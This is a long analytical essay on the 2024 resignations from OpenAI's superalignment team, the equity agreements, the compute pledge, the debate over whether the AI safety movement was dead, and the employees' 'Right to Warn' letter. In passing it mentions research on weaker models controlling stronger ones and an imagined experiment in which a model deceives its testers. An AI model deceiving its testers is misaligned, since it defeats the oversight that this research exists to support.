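OpenAI told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources considered this a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". On Saturday Altman apologised. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but wrote that he had not known about it. He added that the company was already changing the paperwork.

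Leaked documents then cast doubt on Altman's account. In a second article for Vox, on 22 May, Piper reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, and that several passages gave OpenAI wide powers to take that equity back. In two cases, OpenAI had given departing staff seven days to sign a long, complicated agreement. When one man refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him he could not take part in its organised share sales unless he signed. Without those sales, his shares would be of little use to him.

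Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman had known about the threats. His signature makes him responsible for the terms but doesn't prove he knew about the threats, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. OpenAI apologised again, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

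Before 17 May, a reader could reasonably have taken the lack of complaints from former staff as a sign that they had few. Once Piper had shown that, under the agreements, a complaint might cost somebody millions of dollars, a reader could infer very little from their silence or their praise. That includes the praise in Sutskever's farewell, although Piper did not report whether he had signed. Not everyone who kept quiet was necessarily alarmed, since most people who leave a company have nothing dramatic to say about it.

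In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, another Vox report, Sigal Samuel explained that employees who cared about safety had lost faith in Altman. This was a more ordinary explanation than the theory on social media, where people were asking "What did Ilya see?", that Sutskever had come across a terrifying new system. One of the insiders who spoke anonymously described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Samuel counted at least five other safety-conscious employees who had quit or been pushed out since November.

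Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, let Vox use his name and said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". When he left in April, he refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and expected this to cost him shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. He still could not tell everything he knew, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he was hired.

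### Whether OpenAI kept the 20% pledge

Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check, because OpenAI had made its 20% pledge in public. Kahn's sources said the company never came close to keeping it. They said OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the superalignment team its requests had been refused, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. TechCrunch heard a similar account from a member of the team.

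The team published some research, including a paper in December 2023 about getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Several sources blamed the shortage on Sutskever's absence, because nobody else on the team had enough influence in the company to win an argument about chips.

Two years later, Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If so, OpenAI did not keep the promise as most people had understood it.

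The vague wording of the pledge leaves OpenAI a technical defence. The four years run until July 2027, and if most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, 1% or 2% in the first would be on schedule. OpenAI also told US senators that it had promised the compute "to AI safety over a multi-year period", which could include work by other teams. But nobody had told the superalignment team, which needed chips in 2024, that it was on such a schedule, and OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year.

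### Salib's two possibilities

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave the fullest argument for treating the exits as a warning, in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), a guest essay for the law and security site Lawfare. OpenAI had itself warned that its work threatened humanity with extinction, and Salib thought it was "wildly irresponsible" for the company to then disband its superalignment team after ten months, however much it had learned in that time. Readers who think AI is harmless can still accept this criticism, because it measures OpenAI only against its own claims.

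Salib then asked why anyone worried about catastrophic AI risk would leave OpenAI, arguably the best place in the world for such a person. It had the most advanced models to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money, and an employee there would be well placed to raise the alarm if a truly dangerous system appeared. Leike, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had also worked on governance, were giving up perhaps their best chance to make progress on the problem they considered most important. He concluded that they would do so only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

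Salib also considered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have solved alignment, or found that its systems would never be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the heads of an obsolete department might have been trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because Leike and Sutskever could both have moved to equally prestigious and well-paid work on making AI more capable, without leaving OpenAI. Leike had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones, and Sutskever had helped to create GPT-2.

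Salib believed this left "just two possibilities". Either the technology was still extremely risky and OpenAI had abandoned public safety for profit, or the people who had left, including the directors, were all "delusional" and OpenAI's unusual structure and extinction warnings had been a kind of performance art. He found the first much more likely. Companies with dangerous products, such as cigarettes and opioids, usually hide the danger, so he did not believe OpenAI had invented a danger as a marketing trick.

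Max Read had argued the reverse in November, that warnings of extinction advertised how powerful the companies' products were. Salib's comparison is only a partial rebuttal. A cigarette company that admits its product is deadly will lose smokers, but OpenAI's warnings were mostly about systems that did not exist yet, so they could make ChatGPT seem more impressive without scaring away many customers.

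Salib's choice between neglect and delusion also leaves out an honest disagreement about how to make AI safe. After Leike's thread, Altman and Brockman wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). According to Kahn, they wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised the question of whether OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI. The headline of Holmes' newsletter in The Information, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested a more favourable view of the change.

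It is reasonable to spread safety researchers among the teams that build models, because they may notice problems sooner and have more say in the design. A separate team is better protected from product deadlines and can work on problems that no current product has. But a dispute about method does not fully explain Leike's complaints. His team also ran experiments, which is why it needed chips, and managers had been refusing its requests well before the company broke it up.

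In September 2024, OpenAI set up a mission alignment team to promote its stated mission, and it later dissolved that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams. This team had a different job from Leike's, so its dissolution adds only a little support to Salib's case.

### What a protest resignation is evidence of

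A made-up example helps show how strong Salib's inference is. Imagine 100 AI companies, of which 30 neglect safety and 70 are careful. Half of the neglectful companies lose their head of safety to a protest resignation. So do one in ten of the careful ones, perhaps because of a personal feud or a frustrated ambition. That makes 15 resignations at neglectful companies and 7 at careful ones. If all we know about a company is that it had such a resignation, the chance that it is neglectful is 15 in 22, or about 68%, compared with 30% before we knew of the resignation.

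The answer depends heavily on how often people resign in protest from careful companies.

| Illustrative chance of a protest resignation at a careful company | Chance that the company is neglectful, after a resignation |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% (no change) |

Salib's point about what the researchers gave up supports the top row, because few people make a large sacrifice over a minor quarrel. But Leike gave up less than Salib supposed. Before the end of May he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, to "continue the superalignment mission", as Fortune (2024) reported. The move suggests that he was sincere about the work, but having a good job to go to also makes it easier to resign over a disagreement.

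Kokotajlo's exit was more costly. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he may not have lost his shares. But his decision is informative because he believed he was giving them up when he refused to sign.

The resignations are also stronger evidence if they were independent. A second protest resignation at the same company would raise the estimate from 68% to about 91% if it had nothing to do with the first. But OpenAI's safety researchers worked together, shared many beliefs and had been through the same crisis in November. If one person leaves mainly because another has, the second exit adds very little evidence. In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months. That share is striking, but it would be more useful alongside the turnover in the rest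 of the company.

The resignations are evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but they are much weaker evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, because people who join a superalignment team already believe it is. They may leave in protest if the company denies them what they need, whether or not they are right about the technology. Likewise, an inspector who quits a nuclear power company in protest gives people a reason to worry about its maintenance, but no new reason to think radiation is harmful.

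Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that very advanced AI would be hard to control. Because insiders might have seen something that outsiders had not, they might judge the resignations 20% more likely if the danger was real than if it was not. Their estimate would then rise only to just under 12%. Leike did not report any such discovery, and Samuel's sources were more pessimistic about Altman than about the technology.

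She could still reasonably become more worried about a catastrophe, because that also depends on how companies behave. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control, and that if it is, a careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a neglectful one a 50% chance. Before the resignation she put the chance that OpenAI was neglectful at 30%, which made her overall estimate 2.9%. If she raises the chance of neglect to 68%, her overall estimate rises to about 4%, even if she still thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control.

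### How the exits changed the view of November 2023

Salib thought the resignations changed how the firing should be understood. He wrote that in November it was perhaps possible to see the board's quarrel with Altman as "pure corporate politics", with directors resenting a powerful founder as they might at any company. That became harder to believe after several people who worried about AI risk also left, and some said publicly that they no longer trusted the company's leaders. The directors now looked like the first of several groups to lose that trust.

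Salib overstated one part of the connection when he wrote that the board had cited a lack of trust that Altman would share "safety-relevant information". Its announcement had mentioned only his candour. Distrust of Altman is the better link, because the directors said they could not rely on what he told them and Samuel's sources made a similar complaint. Piper also made the connection in her second article, writing that the leaked documents might be starting to reveal some of the issues behind the firing.

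Casey Newton saw a different connection between the firing and the resignations. In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, he wrote that people had "wrongly identified" AI safety as the reason for the firing, and that safety work was widely disparaged as a result. He was therefore not surprised that OpenAI made it a lower priority after Altman returned. If he was right, the crisis helped cause the resignations, so the resignations are not evidence of what caused the crisis.

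The evidence on computing power partly supports Newton. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had worsened after November, but Leike wrote that products had been taking priority over safety for "years". The resignations therefore made it more plausible that the directors had good reasons to distrust Altman, but they were much weaker evidence that a dispute about safety had led to the firing.

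### Columnists that week

Newton's column was mainly about the actress Scarlett Johansson, but he thought her dispute with OpenAI and the end of the superalignment team came from the same desire to win at all costs. "And why bother with superalignment," he asked, "when there's winning to do?" Johansson had turned down Altman's request to use her voice in ChatGPT, and was shocked when OpenAI demonstrated a voice that sounded very much like hers. OpenAI denied copying her and said it had hired another actress.

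The comparison works best as an argument about trust. If Altman was evasive about the voice, that is a reason to doubt his assurances on other subjects, including safety, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI divided its chips among researchers.

Charlie Warzel, whose November article had said that money always wins, also wrote about Johansson. His Atlantic column of 21 May, *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (Warzel, 2024), did not mention the resignations. Warzel quoted Kokotajlo, from a video posted the previous autumn, as one of several OpenAI employees explaining why they were building AGI, but did not tell readers that Kokotajlo had quit in April. In the video, Kokotajlo said that AGI would create so much wealth that everyone could become incredibly rich. Warzel called the company's reasoning "cold, rationalist, and paternalistic".

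Salib's essay, published a day later, described Kokotajlo as a man who had left on principle. Salib thought that people who believed in superintelligence had been restraining OpenAI, while Warzel thought the belief made its staff feel entitled to ignore everybody else's rules. Kokotajlo's career fits both descriptions. He helped build the technology because he thought it would transform the world, and he left because he did not trust the company to handle it.

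Some commentators did not share the safety team's fears. Timothy B. Lee posted that he was not worried about extinction and was not upset by the team's end. But Altman had claimed to be worried, so Lee wanted to know whether Altman had changed his mind, disliked the team's approach or thought the team was badly managed. That is a fair question whichever side is right about AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was glad that OpenAI had marginalised the group. He argued that researchers should first have some idea how to design a system "smarter than a house cat". AI's progress since then has made that comparison much less persuasive.

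In June, after current and former employees published an open letter about safety, Newton counted the May resignations as part of a wave of "conscientious objectors". In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he noted that Google and Meta had had such people too, and that most OpenAI employees seemed content. Tyler Cowen drew almost the opposite lesson from the same departures in his column on the supposed death of the safety movement.

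### Two former directors and their successors

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley broke their silence in a guest essay for The Economist on Sunday 26 May. They defended the decision to fire Altman as part of the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect OpenAI's mission. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported their view that events since then, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, boded ill for the company's "experiment in self-governance". They concluded that companies under pressure to make a profit could not be relied on to govern themselves, and that governments had to regulate AI.

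The essay's most quoted claim was that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder presented this as Toner and McCauley's own accusation, but they had attributed it to senior leaders at OpenAI who had complained to the board.

The two women had first-hand knowledge of Altman's dealings with the board before November 2023, although they were also defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. Their comments on the resignations deserve less weight, because by then they had been outside the company for six months and the departures of safety researchers were public knowledge.

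Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist on 30 May. They rejected the former directors' account and cited the WilmerHale review, which had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to Altman's firing. In six months of nearly daily contact, they wrote, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", and they regretted that Toner kept revisiting matters the review had examined. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) described the exchange as a week of "dueling op-eds".

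Taylor and Summers' praise does little to answer the old board's complaint, which was about how Altman had treated other directors earlier. Having just lost his job for a lack of candour, he had good reason to be open with the people who could fire him again. Their experience is better evidence that the new board could work with him, which was a fair point to make to readers wondering who was supervising OpenAI.

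Both sides agreed that AI needed effective regulation. But Toner and McCauley wanted it because they thought OpenAI had failed to govern itself, while Taylor and Summers defended the board's ability to do its job.

Gary Marcus took the former directors' side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He accepted some of what Taylor and Summers wrote in their essay but doubted that they had written it in good faith. He pointed out that in November the old directors had agreed to restore Altman and give up control when the alternative was the company's collapse, and he took this as proof that they had wanted OpenAI to survive. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the directors had set out to destroy the company, but it does not show that their complaints about Altman were accurate.

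## May and June 2024: the claim that the AI safety movement was dead

A few days after Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in his Bloomberg Opinion column that "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement ..." Cowen saw no reason to panic, because he thought the work of actually making AI safer was just beginning.

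Cowen did not mention the resignations in his column. Neither a licensed copy, Financial Advisor's *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*, nor the version published on 23 May, The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, names Leike or Sutskever. Cowen explained on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, that he had drafted the column before some of the controversies at OpenAI and that his argument did not rely on any interpretation of them. Others connected the column to events at OpenAI. Capelouto's *The AI safety movement is waning* (2024), a Semafor news analysis of 21 May, reported his verdict alongside the end of the superalignment team.

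### Cowen's case

Cowen thought the movement had probably peaked in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Cowen had called this a bad idea at the time, and he noted that the proposal failed.

He then listed signs that opinion had moved the other way. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, and a working group of senators had published guidance on AI policy. They wanted the government to spend heavily on AI research and keep America ahead of China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better products that spring, and competition was pushing them to go further. Stock markets were reaching new highs, which, he wrote, was "not what we would expect if the end of the world were nigh".

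Scholars seemed calm too. Top scientists were not publishing models in Science or Nature that predicted the end of the world. Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had since published a model in which AI added only modestly to the world's GDP. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to spread the idea of existential risk, had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed. Cowen saw the hundreds of bills before state legislatures as the biggest remaining obstacle to AI, and thought Congress was more interested in speeding AI up than in holding it back.

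He ended by arguing that nobody had solved, or could have solved, the safety problems of the printing press or the computer in advance. People dealt with the problems as they came up, and printing was a boon even though some dangerous books got published. He thought AI companies should likewise "forge ahead", offer their systems to users and improve them along the way.

### Whether the movement had lost its influence

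The failure of the pause letter shows that the movement could not get its most ambitious demand, but the letter is a strange choice for the movement's peak. The statement on extinction that Altman signed came two months later, followed by President Biden's executive order in October and the British summit on AI safety in November. On his blog, Cowen made the milder claim that "AI safetyism" as an intellectual movement "has peaked", which means it could still have a good deal of influence.

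Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, mocked the column's timing. "Rarely has timing of attempted inception of such a claim been worse," he wrote in *AI #65*, adding that Cowen had told him he was not retracting anything. The timing is weaker evidence against Cowen's claim than it looks, because safety researchers were in the news that week largely for losing a struggle inside OpenAI, as one would expect if Cowen was right about their influence.

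Mowshowitz gave better evidence in the same newsletter, noting that California's Senate had just passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most powerful models. Fortune reported that groups with ties to effective altruism backed it. Cowen had complained of a California bill that would require "pre-approval for advanced systems". If he meant SB 1047, he was wrong about what it required, which Mowshowitz described as an evaluation by the developer. The movement was strong enough to get the bill through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it that September.

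Mowshowitz's fuller reply was about the Senate guidance. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, he went through the document line by line and found much of what the safety movement had been asking for:

- money for the US AI Safety Institute and for testing AI systems;
- a framework for deciding when developers must have a model evaluated before release;
- an investigation of how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be;
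- possible export controls on powerful AI systems;
- a way to decide when a system is so dangerous that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets.

He thought the last idea was bold, and did not remember considering it before. The senators had presented all this as ordinary national security and product testing. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" each appeared only once, in an appendix, and "extinction" did not appear at all. He wished they had been plainer, but found it "hard not to consider this a win".

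Other readers of the guidance sided more with Cowen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was pleased that it did not name what he called "existential risk lunacy". The Wall Street Journal's editorial board treated the document as a disguised spending bill in an editorial headlined "The AI Pork Barrel Arrives". The senators had proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI. The board asked why Washington needed to subsidise an industry in which Goldman Sachs estimated private American investment would reach $82 billion the following year.

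Cowen described the senators' priorities fairly, since extinction was a topic for only part of the last two of their nine forums. But his column did not mention their safety proposals at all. Neither he nor Mowshowitz could learn much more from the document, because it mostly encouraged other committees to consider issues.

The international evidence was just as mixed. On 21 May, sixteen AI companies made new safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and European Union ministers approved a law on the use of AI. Yet Capelouto also cited the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who pointed out in Fast Company that far fewer people attended the Seoul summit than the British one six months earlier, and thought the push for a global agreement was faltering. Cowen had good reason to write in May 2024 that the movement was losing ground, but "died" looks wrong in December 2026. In September, Axios' *Labs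 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers urging governments to impose restraint.

### What stock prices can show

Cowen's remark about the markets is his only evidence that draws on many people with money at stake. It supports only the limited conclusion that most investors did not expect AI to kill everyone within a few years. If they had, they would have had little reason to pay record prices for shares.

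A small chance of catastrophe is much harder to see in prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock index stands at 100 and investors come to believe there is a 5% chance that AI will make every share worthless. If nothing else changes, the index should fall to about 95, which is an unremarkable drop. But if they also expect that, without a catastrophe, AI will raise profits enough to make the index worth 115, the index should rise to 95% of 115, or about 109, despite the risk.

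Prices can also stay wrong about extinction for longer than they can about a bank's collapse. An investor who correctly foresees a bank's collapse can sell its shares short: she borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back for less after the collapse. Her selling pushes the price down, so the price comes to reflect what she knows. If she shorts the whole market because she expects AI to kill everyone, she loses money if she is wrong. Even if she is right, she benefits only if other investors become afraid long enough before the disaster for her to spend her profits.

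Cowen has argued that people in the safety movement should bet against the market anyway, to show that they are sincere. An essay on the investment blog Model Thinking, reposted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), contrasts this with the opposite advice, to buy shares in AI companies, because AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably make its owners a lot of money first. On that view, high prices for AI shares are compatible with fear of AI, and may even partly result from people taking its power seriously.

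Investors also know only what companies tell them, so in May 2024 they had no way to price in whatever OpenAI's researchers had seen and could not talk about.

### Journals and philosophers

Cowen's claim about Science and Nature was hard to refute because it was narrow. He asked for models that predict the end of the world. Capelouto quoted a letter on AI risk that Science had just published, which called for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". A letter is not a model, but it shows that the subject had not disappeared from leading journals. It is also unclear what a proper model of an AI catastrophe would have looked like in 2024, since scientists build models from data and there was no data on systems smarter than people.

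Acemoglu's forecast of small gains from AI is weak evidence against worrying about its dangers. Cowen thought Acemoglu's model underestimated what AI would do, and a model of economic growth leaves out most ways a technology could be dangerous. Acemoglu was also consistent in signing the pause letter and then forecasting small gains. He had been worried about jobs, wages and democracy, and if the benefits of AI are small, less is lost by waiting.

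Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, is about what people would do with their lives if AI went well. It does not predict that AI will go well. Cowen wrote that Bostrom's institute closed for "unknown reasons". If the reasons are unknown, readers can't infer from the closure whether the institute's ideas had failed.

### Whether building makes AI safer

Cowen's advice to build first and correct later resembles Andrew Stuttaford's argument from November, and both work badly for a mistake nobody could recover from. The advice suits the printing press better, because a dangerous book does its harm through readers, over years, and other people can answer it.

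Cowen had a strong case for less extreme dangers. Companies learned a lot about misuse from watching how millions of people used chatbots. But somebody has to look for the faults, and have enough time and authority to get them fixed before the next release. Leike had just said that such work was losing out to products at OpenAI. If he was right, the push to develop products was getting in the way of correcting their faults. The resignations that Cowen left out therefore matter more to this part of his argument than to his claim about the movement's influence.

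### The open letter of 4 June

Two weeks later, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six of the OpenAI signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

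The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know things about these risks that outsiders do not, and have financial reasons to keep that knowledge private. Until governments supervise the companies properly, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They said whistleblower laws do not help much, because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

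They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares that people have already earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

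The letter described no incident, dangerous product or broken rule, and it did not accuse any company by name. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn public trust, and that a protected right to speak was a first step.

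Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told The New York Times that he had urged Altman the previous year to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. He also forecast a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* repeated both figures. Readers could see from them how frightened he was, but could not check them against anything at OpenAI. The company replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

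### A hostile reply from inside OpenAI

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and cared about AGI risk himself, attacked it in a public post that Mowshowitz reproduced. Achiam thought it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right. He called this "obviously crazy" because some AI companies' secrets could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He also feared that the letter would damage trust. Staff had long been free to worry about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not leak.

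Achiam overstated how much the signatories wanted. They accepted that people should use an anonymous internal process first and avoid unnecessary disclosure. But they also wrote that employees should stay free to raise their concerns publicly until an adequate process existed. None existed yet, so Achiam was right that the letter could have allowed disclosures immediately. Mowshowitz, who supported the signatories, also thought the fourth principle was "asking a lot".

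Achiam's description of a tolerant company is harder to accept. OpenAI had only just stopped asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the superalignment researcher it had fired in April, said on a podcast that he had received an official warning for sharing a memo with the board after a serious security incident. He had written the memo about weak protection against foreign spies. When OpenAI later fired him for leaking, he said, it told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. This is one side of a dispute, but by his account he got into trouble for raising a concern with the company's own board.

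### Newton's Rorschach test

In his Platformer column on the letter, Casey Newton described a pattern he had seen before. A technology company hires idealists to make its products safer, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and cuts their budget. When some of them speak out, the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is everybody's job.

He expected the letter to work as a "Rorschach test". Readers who already feared AI would be glad that some insiders took the danger seriously, while those who did not would see more doomers predicting disaster without compelling evidence.

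Newton was disappointed himself. The only specific complaint he found in the Times' report was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He admitted that the safety argument had begun to feel tedious, because over the past year the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The signatories had not connected their general alarm to particular products and decisions, or explained what safe development would look like in practice.

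He allowed that the agreements the employees had signed might explain why their charges seemed so thin. That is plausible for Kokotajlo, who was still bound by a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot explain Nanda's silence. A signatory bound to secrecy would also have written much the same letter whether he knew a terrible secret or was only vaguely uneasy. Secrecy is therefore a reason not to count the lack of detail heavily against the signatories, but the evidence is still missing.

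Newton preferred a 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner published the same day, which described a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the problem of controlling it. Newton thought its hypotheses were still untestable, but it left him convinced that companies should prioritize alignment research. He also agreed with the signatories' main demand, that people inside AI companies who are worried about what they see should be able to say so openly. Even a reader who shares none of their fears can support this, since open discussion would also expose weak warnings.

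### The case for a right to warn

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who was also the employees' lawyer, made their case in a guest essay for CNN. The following week, he told Gazetteer SF that he was looking at "every legal option", including suing OpenAI, and that he now represented 15 former employees, five more than when he wrote the essay. Only seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so many of those who wanted legal protection had not signed it. They may have wanted a lawyer because they knew something alarming, or only because they could not tell what their contracts let them say.

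The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz supported the letter for a different reason. In *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble* (2024), he argued that so many safety employees had left because the way OpenAI worked made them uneasy that it might overlook future dangers, not because of a secret breakthrough. If he was right, most of them did not have the revelation Newton was waiting for. But employees can also give specifics about a bad process, such as a skipped test or a refused request.

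### What would have persuaded a sceptic

The charges against OpenAI in the summer of 2024 differed a great deal in how far an outsider could check them.

| Charge | What a reporter could check | What it would show if true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is "recklessly racing" to AGI | Very little, without examples | That a former employee disapproved of its pace |
| There is a 70% chance of catastrophe | Nothing yet | How worried one well-informed person was |
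| Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public without proper checks | The dates, the model and any record of approval | That a safety procedure had failed |
| OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o | The test schedule and the launch date | That a product deadline had squeezed safety work |

The charge about Microsoft turned out to be substantially right. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used GPT-4. Newton had treated the charge fairly given what he knew, since he had only a secondhand belief and a flat denial to go on. A dated email or the safety board's minutes would have made the denial much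 harder to maintain. Kelsey Piper's leaked documents had done this in May, when OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days.

In July, an anonymous source told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the GPT-4o launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. The charge concerned a named product, and OpenAI had to answer in detail. Its representative accepted that the timing had been tight, according to the Sun Journal, but said managers had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. Readers could judge whether that plan was good enough, but the word "reckless" had given them nothing specific to assess.

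Even good documentation that a test had been rushed would not have answered Cowen, who doubted the danger as well as the movement. Persuading him would have taken evidence about the technology, such as an experiment that other researchers could repeat, in which a model deceived its testers. Outsiders can run such experiments on released models without breaking any agreement, but insiders have better access to unreleased ones. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August that there had been a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risk at OpenAI.

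Some of the most persuasive evidence would also be unsafe to print. A precise account of how to steal a model would convince many sceptics, but it would also help spies. The letter's second principle would address this problem by letting a regulator examine the confidential material and tell the public whether the complaint was serious. Columnists would still have to trust the regulator, but they would no longer have to choose between believing an anonymous employee and believing a company spokesperson.

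## What later testimony showed about why Altman was fired

When columnists wrote about the firing in November 2023, no director had publicly given an example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. Examples came out over the next two and a half years in press reports, interviews, two books and finally a trial. Nearly all are about whether Altman told people the truth. Some are also about safety, because he allegedly misdescribed a safety check.

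### A research paper and a podcast

On 21 November 2023, while Altman was still negotiating his return, The New York Times reported that he had argued with Helen Toner a few weeks earlier over a paper she co-wrote at Georgetown. Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, instead of adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to set off. Altman told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

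The complaint against Altman was about honesty, though the paper was partly about safety. In December, BNN Bloomberg's sources said he had misrepresented directors' views to other directors while trying to get Toner to resign. A person familiar with his thinking told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that Altman had been "ham-fisted" about it but had not tried to manipulate the board.

Ilya Sutskever's later testimony makes it harder to see the firing as a defence of Toner's paper, because he was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman and had largely agreed with him about the paper. In a 2025 deposition, published in part as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like that. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

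Ezra Klein discussed the firing with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton on his podcast soon afterwards. In the extract that New Savanna posted on 2 December, Klein said people on both sides had assured him that AI safety had not caused the dispute. He had refused to believe it at first, because a disagreement about safety seemed so fundamental to a company like OpenAI. He also thought the directors had not acted "on very strong grounds".

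Klein asked whether the two sides had disagreed about safety, and his unnamed sources on both sides apparently said no. Their agreement matters because the directors' allies had a reason to say otherwise, since a safety motive would have made a disastrous week look more honourable. Altman's allies had an obvious reason to deny that he was careless about safety. Still, the answer could be truthful even if the directors suspected that Altman was misleading them about safety.

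### The WilmerHale review

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of findings by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the findings.

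The published summary contains the most authoritative statement that the firing was not about safety, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers relied on it when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. But the summary does not specify whether trust broke down because Altman deceived the directors or because they became suspicious without good reason.

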